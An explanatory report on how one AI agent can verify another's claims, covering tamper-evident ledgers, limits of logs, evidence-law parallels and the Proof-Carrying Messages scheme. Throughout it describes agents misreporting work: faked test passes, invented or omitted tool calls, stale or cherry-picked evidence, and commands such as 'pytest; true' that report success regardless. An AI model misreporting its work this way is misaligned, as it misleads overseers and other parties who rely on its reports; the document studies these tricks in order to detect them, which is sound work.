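
In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before any of the 84 runs, which were driven by GPT-5.5, existed. The comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations. The check for added or rewritten text flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for missing text flagged some, but only for tool calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped. An earlier test exposed 109 of 115 altered records, but its false-alarm rate is harder to judge. With the exceptions named in advance, the rules flagged 37 of 115 clean records.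 That fell to one only after the researchers read the records and added more exceptions.

The researchers also tried to defeat their own method. In 14 runs, a program changed the output of a failing test to a pass before it reached either the model or the ledger, so the ledger's copy of the conversation contained the same false output. But the ledger also held the exit code, a number that a program returns when it stops and that normally shows whether it succeeded. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. In another test, a model with access to the rules tried to insert false text. It failed whenever it wrote something new, but got past the rules in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the record. A one-line change to the rules stopped this in a second round, but also caused false alarms on 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

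The study covers only five harnesses, tasks of at most seven minutes, and one operator. A ledger can show that the model produced an agent's words, but not whether they are true. It also misses changes to the text of a run's final tool output, which never goes back to the model, unless the exit code disagrees. The method assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest, which B may not want to assume if A's operator runs both the harness and the ledger. Model providers can help because they may keep their own copies of the traffic. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of all 708 calls in the strictest test, and every one matched the ledger exactly.

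### Integrity is not completeness

No reader can detect an omission that leaves no trace. Zhao's October 2026 book chapter, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a version of this for claims such as "a person approves every external email". To make such a claim checkable, whoever makes it must specify in advance the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim is true. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses, but Zhao points out that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

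Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy:

- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action, and each action followed the policy.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish at least one violation.
- **Undecidable:** anything else, in which case the auditor names the missing record.

The proof compares two worlds. In both, the agent sent emails *a* and *b* with approval, and its log lists them. In the second world, it also sent email *c* without approval and left it out of the log. The two logs are identical, including their hashes and signatures, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". A checkpoint held by a witness doesn't help, because it covers the same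 entries in both worlds.

The auditor needs a record that would differ between the two worlds, written by someone neither the agent nor its operators control. For example, if every outgoing email must pass through a mail gateway, the gateway's log contains *c*. A complete record of approvals with none for *c* contradicts the claim.

Zhao works through an invented case in which a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders. The policy requires a person to use the firm's authorisation server to approve the recipient and the attachment before each email is sent.

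- For one email, the agent's log, the server and the gateway all agree, so that email followed the policy.
- For a second, the agent logged a confirmation in its own chat window, but the server's complete log has no approval. This one email contradicts the claim about the whole month.
- For a third, the server's log for that hour is lost. The missing approval may have existed, so the email is undecidable.
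- The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway recorded a fourth. Other people may use the same account, so nobody can yet tell whether the agent sent it. This email is also undecidable.

The proof is sound but depends on its assumptions. Zhao assumes that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them. This is generous, since Dai and colleagues easily made a harness do both, but dropping the assumption would only make claims harder to support. It matters more that the proof requires an accurate outside record and a gateway that no action can bypass. Such a gateway may be hard to guarantee for an agent that can run arbitrary code. Zhao has not yet tested the method on real records.

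### What B can take from A's log

Suppose A sends B entry 3, "41 passed, 0 failed", with an inclusion proof and a checkpoint countersigned by a witness. B can be confident that this entry was in the log when the witness countersigned and has not changed since.

B should then ask who wrote the entry. If A's harness wrote it, the entry is still a self-report, even if no model reworded the test output, and B has to trust the harness and whoever runs it. The test server's own record of the run would not depend on either. (Such a record could also travel with A's message.)

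B should also ask who could have changed the log before the witness countersigned it. If the tests ran on Monday and the first checkpoint dates from Friday, anyone who controlled the harness had four days to rewrite the log. A checkpoint within a minute of the tests would have left them very little time. The length of the gap matters less than whether anyone with a reason to alter the log had access to it during that time.

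Possible gaps in a log matter more for some conclusions than for others. B needs only one accurate entry to conclude that the tests passed in a particular run. But to conclude that A has not already requested this refund elsewhere, B needs a complete record, which A's log can't provide however many valid entries it has. B should query the payment server instead, since every refund has to go through it.

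*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) suggests a rough measure of gaps, the share of expected events that the records contain. If the shop's procedure calls for five recorded steps per refund and B can confirm four, coverage is 80%. B must get the list of expected steps from somewhere other than A's log. Otherwise, any step missing from the log would also be missing from the list, and coverage would appear to be 100%. Even full coverage doesn't rule out events that weren't on the list.

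Evidence may also be missing because nobody saved it in time. Security systems often respond to a suspicious program by shutting it down, which erases its memory. In *CUSTOS*, Srinivasan and Paramadilok (2026) planted evidence in a running program's memory, then started copying the memory and killing the program at the same time. They lost the evidence in all 1,000 trials. When the shutdown waited for the copy to finish, they kept it in all 1,000. In a related test, waiting took about 0.14 seconds. If A's platform shuts down each agent as soon as it behaves oddly, the runs B would most want to check may have the fewest records.

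## Which records do courts accept without a witness?

The test server keeps its own record of each run, and B prefers that record to A's log. In court, a party offering the record normally calls a witness to explain what it is and where it came from. This often wastes money, because the other side rarely doubts that a company's log is genuine. Rule 902 therefore lists self-authenticating items, which a court accepts as genuine without a witness.

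### Seals and certificates

The first item on the list is a public document with a government seal and an official's signature. According to the drafters' notes, courts accept it because forging one is a crime and forgeries are fairly easy to detect. The other side can still try to prove the document is fake.

A private company has no government seal, so Rule 902(11) lets it use a certificate instead. The records' custodian, or someone else who knows how the company keeps them, certifies that the record meets the first three conditions of the business records exception (listed below). A declaration under penalty of perjury is enough. Before trial, the party offering the record must give the other side reasonable written notice and make the record and certificate available for inspection, so that the other side has a fair chance to challenge them.

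In December 2017, rule-makers added two kinds of certificate for electronic evidence, with the same notice requirement. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process. The certificate must contain everything a witness would have had to tell the court, including how the system works and why its results are accurate. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, describes a Mississippi case about data on the movements of a UPS truck. The court held that the data were not self-authenticating because the certificates didn't address the system's accuracy. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data. The signer certifies that the copy matches the original, normally after comparing their hashes.

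These two certificates settle only that an item is genuine. According to the rule-makers' note, a certificate can show that a spreadsheet came from a certain computer, but the other side can still object that the figures in it are unreliable. (A certificate under Rule 902(11) does more, because it also helps to get the record past the hearsay rule.)

B's operator could ask whoever runs the test server for a similar statement of how the server starts a run, captures the output and stores it. B's operator would have to study this statement only once, when deciding which servers to trust, and B could then check the signature on each record. But a legal certificate carries weight partly because the person who signs it risks prosecution for lying, and an agent's signature puts nobody at such risk. A contract that makes the server's operator pay for false records would come closer to that legal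 penalty.

### Why courts trust routine records

The drafters' notes attribute the reliability of business records to systematic checking, habits of precision, the duty of employees to keep accurate records, and the fact that the business itself relies on them. Rule 803(6) admits a record despite the hearsay rule if it meets five conditions:

1. Someone with knowledge of the event made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time.
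2. The organisation kept the record in the course of a regular activity.
3. Making such records was a regular practice of that activity.
4. A custodian or other qualified witness, or a certificate, shows that the record meets the first three conditions.
5. The other side does not show that the source of the information, or the way someone prepared the record, makes it untrustworthy.

The first condition also applies to whoever supplied the information. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), New York's highest court excluded a police officer's report on a road accident because it repeated statements from bystanders, who, unlike the officer, had no duty to report accurately. Similarly, a payment system can accurately record that a customer gave "arrived broken" as the reason for a refund, but that record is weak evidence that the item was broken on arrival.

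A log that a machine produces without human input doesn't need a hearsay exception, since no person made the statement. But the conditions describe features that make any record more reliable, so B can still use them as a checklist. The table applies them to three records: the log of a build server, which assembles and tests each new version of the shop's software; a payment system's record; and a summary that A writes at the end of a job.

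| Condition | Build server's log | Payment system's record | A's own summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made at the time, from a source with knowledge | Yes, if the server writes it as each test ends | Yes for the amount and time, but the reason may come from the customer | Doubtful, since A writes it afterwards and may rely on earlier summaries |
| Kept in a regular activity | Yes, if the shop uses it to decide what to release | Yes, because the shop's accounts depend on it | Doubtful, if its only use is to persuade B |
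| Making it was regular practice | Yes for automatic runs, but not for a special run that A requested | Yes, with one entry per payment | Yes, if A summarises every job |
| Someone qualified can explain it | The engineer who runs the server | The payment company | Only A's operator |
| Nothing suggests it is untrustworthy | Fails if A can edit the tests | Fails if A can write or change entries | Fails, because A is describing its own work to get a request approved |

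The problem with the summary in the last row is an old one. *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) arose from a railway crossing accident in Massachusetts that killed Hoffman's wife. Two days later, the train's engineer gave a statement to a railroad official and a state investigator. The engineer died before the trial, and the railroad offered his statement as a business record, arguing that it regularly took such statements.

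The Supreme Court held that the trial judge had rightly excluded the statement, which the appeals court had described as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent." Payrolls and bills of lading help a company run a railroad, but the Court wrote that the "primary utility" of accident reports "is in litigating, not in railroading." If regular record-keeping were enough, any company could produce admissible evidence in its own favour by routinely recording its employees' versions of events.

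A's summary is much like the engineer's statement, since A is describing its own conduct to an agent that is about to judge the result. The fact that A writes a summary after every job doesn't distinguish the two, because the railroad's practice was regular too.

Later courts have accepted some accident reports. In *Lewis v. Baker* (1975), a federal appeals court accepted a railroad's reports on a brakeman's injury. The employees who wrote them had not been involved in the accident and were not likely targets of a lawsuit, and federal regulations required the railroad to file such reports. A build server is in a similar position if A does not control it.

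The advisory committee for Rule 803(6) was uneasy about making motive the test, because courts had never excluded business records merely for being self-serving. A shop's invoices help the shop when it sues for payment, and courts admit them anyway. B should therefore not reject a record just because it helps A, since nearly everything A chooses to send will do that. A more useful test is whether the record would exist if A had never asked for the refund. The build server would have logged its nightly run anyway, but the summary would not exist.

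English law makes a similar distinction by statute. Section 117 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 admits business documents in criminal trials, but adds further conditions if someone prepared the document for a criminal investigation or for pending or expected proceedings. In most such cases, the person who supplied the information must be unavailable or unlikely to remember the matter.

Even with a routine log, A can choose which run to send. If some tests pass or fail at random, A could run them ten times and forward only the one run that passed. The build server's log of that run would be genuine and accurate, but B would have to ask the server for every run of that version to see the other nine.

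### Is a genuine record an accurate one?

Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate an item by describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. The drafters gave X-rays and computers as examples. A witness can't look inside a patient to compare the bone with the picture, so the court has to hear how the machine made the picture.

Edward Imwinkelried, a scholar of evidence law, wants this provision repealed because it concerns whether a system works, while the other examples in Rule 901(b) concern whether an item is what a party says it is. A ticket printed by a badly adjusted scale, for example, is genuine but shows the wrong weight. Imwinkelried also argues that courts should not validate systems under the low standard for authentication. A jury can still decide that a letter is a forgery, but it is less able to discover that a complicated machine is unreliable.

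The Texas essay is more concerned with the opposite error, in which courts demand proof of accuracy before they accept an item as genuine. In one example, a court in New York refused to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages in advance, because the government's certificate did not establish the "origins or reliability" of the information. In another, the Eighth Circuit considered whether a woman who had tracked missing mail with an Apple AirTag had shown that the device was accurate, although she did not know how it worked internally.

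To see how often courts use the provision, the essay surveyed federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed authentication under it, and found only 19. Nearly all concerned fairly complex electronics, such as phones, computers and GPS data, rather than the scales and blood pressure machines that the Advisory Committee's Reporter had mentioned as reasons to keep the provision. The party offering the evidence had relied on the provision in just two cases. In ten of the other 17, the court still found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible. Thirteen of the 19 opinions also mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge, which could usually authenticate the evidence instead.

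This is good evidence that the provision rarely matters in written opinions, but it can't show how often parties use the provision without a dispute. The essay recommends keeping the provision for now, because it may be the only check on the accuracy of some digital evidence that doesn't come from AI. In November 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also decided not to abolish the provision without further study, though it conceded that the provision is "an odd fit for an authenticity rule."

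B should ask separately whether a record came from the build server and whether the server's results are reliable, because the answers lead to different actions. If the record didn't come from the server, B has reason to suspect the sender and should get the real record. If it did, but the server often reports passes for broken software, a fresh copy won't help and B needs another kind of evidence.

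### When the output is a judgement

"41 passed, 0 failed" describes what happened when a fixed set of tests ran, while "this code is safe" is an opinion. Rule 803(6) covers recorded opinions and diagnoses as well as events, so a hospital's file can show what a doctor concluded. But good record-keeping doesn't make the doctor's conclusions correct. Similarly, if a log shows that a review agent has called every change safe, the agent might just approve everything.

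US courts test expert opinions under Rule 702. The witness must be qualified, and the party offering the opinion must show that four things are more likely true than not:

- The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury or judge.
- The testimony is based on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

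To apply this to the review agent, B would need to know which files the agent read and whether it saw the other software that the code calls. Someone should also have measured how often the agent is right, using code with known flaws. The last condition, which is easy to overlook, is that the agent now running must have the same model and instructions as the one measured, and the code it reviews must resemble the code in the study.

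Suppose the agent approves 20% of unsafe changes and rejects 10% of safe ones. If one change in ten is unsafe, about 2% of the changes it approves are unsafe. If half are unsafe, perhaps because an attacker is submitting them, about 18% of the changes it approves are unsafe. An attacker would also look for flaws that the agent tends to miss, so the real share would probably be higher.

A security expert who testifies that the code is safe has to satisfy Rule 702, which applies to witnesses. But a party might avoid the rule by offering a program's conclusion through a witness who doesn't know how the program works. The Advisory Committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The version published for comment on August 15, 2025 applied Rule 702's four standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have covered the same evidence from a witness. It exempted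 the output of "simple scientific instruments".

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments by the time the comment period closed in February 2026, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Many critics thought the draft too broad. The American Association for Justice pointed out in *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026) that "machine-generated" could cover everything from household appliances to mobile phones, and that courts readily accept most of that evidence from ordinary witnesses. The New York City Bar Association found the draft unclear about computers, which are not simple instruments but often only report stored data.

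Other critics objected to borrowing Rule 702's standards. Testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for a January hearing quoted a recommendation that the proposed rule define its own standards, so that readers would not each have to adapt terms meant for human experts to models and algorithms. For example, it is unclear what it would mean for a model to be qualified by experience.

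The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the draft would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A rule that describes how to admit a machine's opinion without an expert could look like an invitation to do so. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported that Roth, who had argued for testing machines' credibility, replied that "the status quo already allows this". To address the complaint that the rule was too broad, Roth suggested that it cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead. That wording would cover a statement such as "this code is safe" but not a stored list of payments.

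The committee's May 2026 rewrite of the draft addresses several of these objections. It covers only products of artificial intelligence, which it defines as machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. It sets out the four standards in its own text. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, although a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. That party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

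These changes were large enough to require another round of public comment. The committee wanted experts to evaluate the new text first, so the text was still under study when the committee reported to its parent body in June. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) gave October 15 as the date of the symposium with experts. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the symposium was to consider whether the rule was necessary at all.

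No version of Rule 707 is in force, and the earliest one could take effect is December 2029, according to the Texas essay. The rule may never take effect at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a different solution in an article whose abstract appears in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. No current rule squarely prevents this testimony, although the hearsay rule would normally exclude it if the officer were repeating another person's conclusion. Bellin would therefore extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, which Roth opposes, as described earlier. Bellin thinks the exceptions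 to the hearsay rule would sort AI evidence well. The business records exception, for example, might admit an entry that an AI system makes routinely and exclude an answer that someone obtained for the trial. B would need more than this, because a routine judgement can still be wrong.

### England's presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission criticised it as impractical, and the courts returned to the presumption.

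At about the same time, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmaster who ran it. According to Mayer Brown's *Technology in Disputes* (2025), Horizon evidence reportedly led to convictions of more than 900 subpostmasters for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, so the yearly rate rose more than sixfold.

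Many of the shortfalls were not real. In 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused errors in branch accounts and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch data remotely. In May 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed many of the convictions at once.

The Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults also contributed to the convictions, and courts later quashed convictions because of it. This failure made the presumption especially harmful, because subpostmasters needed evidence of a fault to rebut it, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. On March 10, 2026, the House of Lords debated an amendment to abolish the presumption (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In another Parallel Parliament extract from the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper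 access to the system.

The amendment would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited a letter from the minister describing stricter rules abroad. In France, for example, a party must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany systems must meet formal test protocols before courts rely on their output. Baroness Chakrabarti, who proposed the amendment, withdrew it after the minister promised to pursue the matter through changes to court rules and guidance for prosecutors.

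Reform has been slow. The government's call for evidence closed in April 2025, and Lord Keen complained in the debate that the government had had long enough to consider the answers, according to Parallel Parliament. On May 1, 2026, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft changes on computer evidence, but only for ministers to discuss with the Lords who had spoken. Its *Minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, became law in June without changing the part on hearsay, and the presumption remains in place.

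The committee's worry is reasonable, because almost every case now involves some computer record. B has the same difficulty, since it can't investigate the payment server before each refund. But B's operator can decide who must produce evidence when something looks wrong. If A's company runs the system and holds its error reports, that company should have to show that the system worked. A sudden jump in reported failures after a software change should also prompt an investigation of the software, as the jump in convictions should have.

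### What EU law presumes about seals and time stamps

The EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014 also relies on presumptions, but they cover much less. An electronic seal is a digital signature that identifies an organisation rather than a person. Under Article 35, courts presume that data with a *qualified* seal came from the organisation named in the seal and have not changed since they were sealed. Under Article 41, courts presume that a qualified time stamp gives the correct date and time and that the stamped data have not changed since.

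"Qualified" means meeting requirements that an ordinary signature doesn't. A qualified seal needs a certificate from a provider supervised by national authorities, and the organisation must keep its signing key in an approved device. A qualified time stamp must use an accurate clock and carry the provider's signature or seal. Providers undergo an audit at least every two years. If a provider causes damage by breaching its duties, the law presumes that it acted intentionally or negligently unless it proves otherwise. Courts can't reject a seal merely because it isn't qualified, but whoever relies on an unqualified one must prove where the data came from.

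A 2024 amendment added qualified electronic ledgers, a category that could cover some agents' logs. Courts presume that the entries in such a ledger are in the right order and unaltered, but not that the ledger is complete or that its entries are true.

If A's company puts a qualified seal on "41 passed, 0 failed", B can therefore hold the company responsible for issuing that text. But the company's software may have applied the seal automatically, without anyone checking the result. Qualified seals and time stamps on Horizon's accounts would have shown which organisation issued the figures and when they existed, but the shortfalls in those accounts would still have been false.

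## Can a message carry evidence that the sender did not write?

B could get the log from the build server before every refund, but the server may be slow or belong to a company that gives B no access. A could instead send the server's record with the request. B would then have to check that the record comes from a source other than A and that it supports A's exact claim.

The most fully worked-out scheme for this is Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), which Ghosh published in October 2026. The name comes from proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a programmer ships a program with a mathematical proof that it is safe, and the recipient verifies the proof with a small checker instead of trusting the programmer. A "proof" in PCM is a signed record of an event, which is weaker than a mathematical proof because it is only as reliable as the party that recorded the event.

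### How the record gets into the message

PCM puts a signer between A and its tools. The signer is a separate service that holds all the keys and keeps a log that A cannot write to. For the refund tests, it works like this:

1. A asks the signer for permission to run the test command. The signer records the request and allows it, refuses it or asks a person.
2. An executor, a program that A does not control, runs the tests and reports the result to the signer over its own authenticated connection.
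3. The signer adds the result to the log.
4. A writes its message to B and attaches the records that support each claim, with Merkle proofs that they are in the log. The signer then signs the whole message, but only in the name of the run that asked.
5. B checks the signature, the proofs and the records against keys it already has, without contacting anyone.

For each of A's commands, the log holds a fingerprint of the command mixed with a random value that only A receives, not the readable command itself. A reveals the command and the random value only for the calls that matter to B, so B can recompute those fingerprints while A's other commands stay private.

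A can also run the tests in its own process and report the results to the signer. The signer logs these results too, but marks them T1, whereas it marks results from the executor T2. Both kinds of record have equally valid signatures and Merkle proofs, so only the mark shows that a T1 result is A's own claim. The signer chooses the mark by checking which program reported the result. If A writes "T2" in its own report, B's verifier (the program that checks the message) ignores that label.

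### Proven, unproven or failed

PCM supports only four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a named person approved a call, that a program reached a particular internet host, and that a program wrote particular contents to a file. To claim that the refund tests passed, A therefore has to name a specific command, such as `pytest tests/test_refund.py` (pytest is a common program for running tests).

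B's verifier gives each claim one of three results. The table shows how A's claim about that command could get each of them.

| What A sends | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The executor's record that this command succeeded (T2) | Proven | Someone other than A reported the result |
| A record that this command succeeded, as reported by A (T1) | Unproven | The result is only A's word |
| No record | Unproven | Nothing supports or contradicts the claim |
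| The executor's record that this command failed | Failed | The record contradicts the claim |
| The executor's record of a different command | Failed | No record matches the claim |
| A record that someone has altered | Failed | The record no longer matches its hash |
| A claim about `pytest; true`, with the executor's record that it succeeded | Failed | This command reports success whatever the tests do |

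"Failed" describes the claim rather than the tests, so a claim fails if A attached the wrong record, even if the tests passed. A claim about `pytest; true` fails even without a record, so A can't get a milder result by leaving the record out.

The verifier rejects the whole message if any claim fails. If no claim fails but some are unproven, the verdict is "accept-unproven", and B should treat the unproven claims as A's testimony. This distinction keeps honest agents' messages from being rejected just because they have no evidence to send. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the verifier marked all of them accept-unproven.

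### A benchmark of 712 lies

To test PCM, Ghosh generated 926 messages from runs in which the tools were actually executed. Test suites passed and failed, programs fetched pages from a local server, and people answered requests for approval. Of these messages, 712 were lies, in 16 classes that included invented events, borrowed records, replayed messages and expired permissions. Each message's label was based on what had happened in the run, not on a verifier's output.

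PCM rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 accept-unproven and accepted 10. Ghosh also modelled what a receiver could check under six deployed protocols. AP2 and Verifiable Intent, both listed in the table, are payment protocols in which an agent carries a signed record of what its user has authorised it to buy.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted (of 712) | Honest messages accepted (of 83) |
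|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 | 83 |
| Signature on the sender's Agent Card (A2A 1.0) | 712 | 83 |
| Signature on the message (Fetch.ai's uAgents) | 702 | 83 |
| Signature on the web request, plus replay checks (RFC 9421) | 682 | 83 |
| Presence of the records in a known log (SCITT) | 550 | 83 |
| Signed purchase authority (Mastercard's Verifiable Intent) | 509 | 67 |
| Signed purchase authority (AP2) | 504 | 67 |
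| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | 365 | 67 |
| PCM | 10 | 69, and 12 more as unproven |

Signatures caught few lies because the lying sender could sign its own false messages. The payment protocols caught most of the lies about authority but none of the 450 lies about tests, hosts and files.

This comparison favours PCM. Ghosh designed the scheme, chose the classes of lies, built the benchmark and wrote the models of the other protocols from their specifications, without running their software. Nobody designed AP2 to check software tests, so its score mostly shows that the benchmark asks about things outside its scope. (In one respect the models favour the payment protocols. They rejected some lies only because the messages lacked data that the models needed, and Ghosh's best estimate for AP2 is 553 accepted lies rather than 504.)

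PCM's own score also needs to be read with caution. In a first round, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh fixed the faults behind 13 of them and retested on a set that shared 875 messages with the first, so the final score partly reflects fixes made after seeing some of the test messages. Receivers also have to distinguish "accept-unproven" from plain acceptance, because one that treated them the same would have acted on 86 of the lies.

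The overhead is modest. A message with one claim is typically 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, and a message about tests is roughly nine times as large as the same message without proof. Checking a message takes about a millisecond, though the sender may have to wait about a second for a checkpoint that covers its latest records. Ordinary code checks the evidence first, so B's language model never has to process it.

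### When two programs read one text differently

In Ghosh's first round, two verifiers that share no code also gave different answers on 5 of 879 messages, all containing numbers like `1e400`. That number is 1 followed by 400 zeros, which is too large for the usual number format. One verifier rejected the message, while the other read the number as infinity. An attacker could exploit this difference by sending its message to whichever receiver is more lenient. Both verifiers now reject these numbers.

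Even a genuine record can lead to a false conclusion if programs read it differently. Some software reads the first number in the internet address `0127.0.0.1` as base 8 because of the leading zero, which gives 87.0.0.1. The Mac that ran the benchmark ignored the zero and connected to 127.0.0.1, its own address. The executor had accurately recorded the address as written, but an early version of PCM concluded that the program had reached 87.0.0.1, a machine it had never contacted. PCM now treats a claim as unproven if it depends on an address written this way.

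### Stale evidence

All ten lies that PCM accepted relied on stale evidence, meaning a true record of a result that no longer holds. In five of them, a test suite passed, someone changed the code, and the suite then failed. The sender cited the pass and left out the failure. In the other five, a program wrote a file twice and the sender cited the first version.

The benchmark contained only ten lies of this kind, and PCM missed all of them. Its overall error rate of 1.4% therefore depends on how many Ghosh chose to include, not on how often stale evidence would turn up in practice. PCM misses these lies for the same reason that a log can't prove something did not happen. A chooses which records to send, so it can show B that the tests passed once but not that they haven't failed since.

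B can refuse evidence that is more than, say, five minutes old, but somebody may change the code one minute after the tests. If B knows when the code last changed, it can refuse any test result from before then. For files, B can hash the copy it has and compare the hash with the record.

Ghosh has designed two stronger remedies for a later version. In one, the signer marks the latest record of A's run in each message, and A has to include every record from the tests up to the marked one. This would expose a later failure in the same run, but not a failure in another agent's run. In the other, the executor fetches a named version of the software into a clean directory, tests it there and records the version. B then compares that version with the one it is about to rely on. The second remedy seems better, because a pass on a version remains relevant for as long as B uses that version.

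### Trusting the signer, and reading the record

PCM moves B's trust from A to the signer. The signer uses one key to sign messages, permissions and log checkpoints, so anyone who steals it can forge all three. Witnesses that countersign the checkpoints can expose a rewritten log, but they don't countersign the messages or permissions.

It also matters who runs the signer. The shop can run one for its own agents and prevent them from accessing it. But if A belongs to a supplier and the supplier runs the signer, B is relying on the supplier's honesty, even if A cannot tamper with the log. The benchmark doesn't test this separation, because the signer and executor ran in the same process.

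The executor also has to be honest and careful, because the verifier decides what kind of tool ran by looking up the recorded name in a fixed list. If an executor recorded a web request under the name of a tool that runs commands, a successful request could count as a successful test.

Even a correct record can mislead if B reads too much into it. The command `go test -run NONE` succeeds without running any tests, because no test is named NONE. A may also have written a configuration file that makes the test program skip the difficult tests. A proven claim means only that the named command ran and reported success. B's operator therefore needs a list of the commands that count as testing refunds, and B should ignore proof about any others.

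### Who writes the record in other designs?

In several related designs, the party that runs the agent still writes the record. In Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's runtime, which does the harness's job, runs each tool and signs a receipt with a key that the model doesn't have. A model that invents a tool call then has no valid receipt to cite. This helps against hallucination, but B still has to trust the runtime. The receipt also uses a shared-key code rather than a public-key signature, so anyone who can check a receipt could also forge one.

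In SCITT, an IETF standard from June 2026, an issuer signs a statement, and a separate transparency service adds it to a log and returns a signed receipt. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues write in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable." The receipt's value to B therefore depends on who issued the statement. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, Emirdag (2026) makes the agent's operator the issuer and has an independent custodian run the log, so the record is a self-report that the operator can't later change without detection.

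*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) states that a receipt does not show that the recorded inputs were true, that a named person approved the exact action beforehand, or that anything happened in the physical world. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent System with Trust-Aware Communication* (Ding, Twabi and colleagues, 2025), two communicating agents post hashes of their request and response to a blockchain. The hashes can settle a dispute about what the agents sent each other, but not about whether it was true.

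In build provenance, the platform that builds the software writes the record of how it did so. SLSA, a set of industry guidelines, advises companies to establish trust in a small number of platforms and then check their many products automatically. SLSA's *Build* guidelines define three levels of assurance:

- **Level 1:** a record exists, but it is trivial to forge.
- **Level 2:** a hosted platform writes and signs the record.
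- **Level 3:** the platform also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps.

PCM's distinction between T1 and T2 applies the same principle to individual claims in a message.

in-toto supplies a common format for such records, including one for test results that in-toto divides into passed, warned and failed tests. An in-toto record identifies the software it describes by its hash. If the build server signs a test result in this format, A can't pass it off as a result for a later version. For the refund tests, this would deal with most of the stale evidence problem today. But provenance says nothing about whether the code is any good, and an attacker inside the build platform can corrupt what it builds, as happened to the software company SolarWinds.

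*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) has the service that an agent calls sign a record of the call. When A asks the payment server for a refund, the server signs a receipt with hashes of the request and the response, encrypts it so that only A's owner can read it, and publishes it in a log. The server received the request directly and is independent of A, so its receipt is better evidence than a record from a signer run by A's company. Creating a receipt takes less than half a millisecond. However, every service has to agree to issue receipts, while PCM works without the services' cooperation. B would also need A's owner to decrypt the receipt and pass it on.

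In hardware attestation, a chip in the computer supplies evidence about the machine. Birkholz and colleagues quote a US government definition in which the hardware stores measurements and digitally signs them, and the party asking checks both the measurements and the signature. The measurements are typically hashes of the software that the machine loaded. B could use them to confirm that a supplier runs an unmodified signer, and so rely less on the supplier's honesty. But unmodified software can still have bugs, and attestation doesn't show whether the refund tests were the right ones. Brömme adds that attestation can increase confidence that a record is complete, but cannot show that nothing happened outside the system.

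A's third statement, that it fetched order 81 from the shop's server, needs another kind of record. An ordinary recording of the connection proves nothing to B. Both ends of a TLS connection share the keys that protect the data, so A could make up a response and encrypt it just as the server would. TLSNotary, a protocol for proving what a website returned, prevents this by splitting the keys between A and a second party, called a notary. A can't forge the response because it never holds the complete keys while the data arrives. A can later show B part of the page and hide the rest, and the website's operator doesn't have to cooperate or know.

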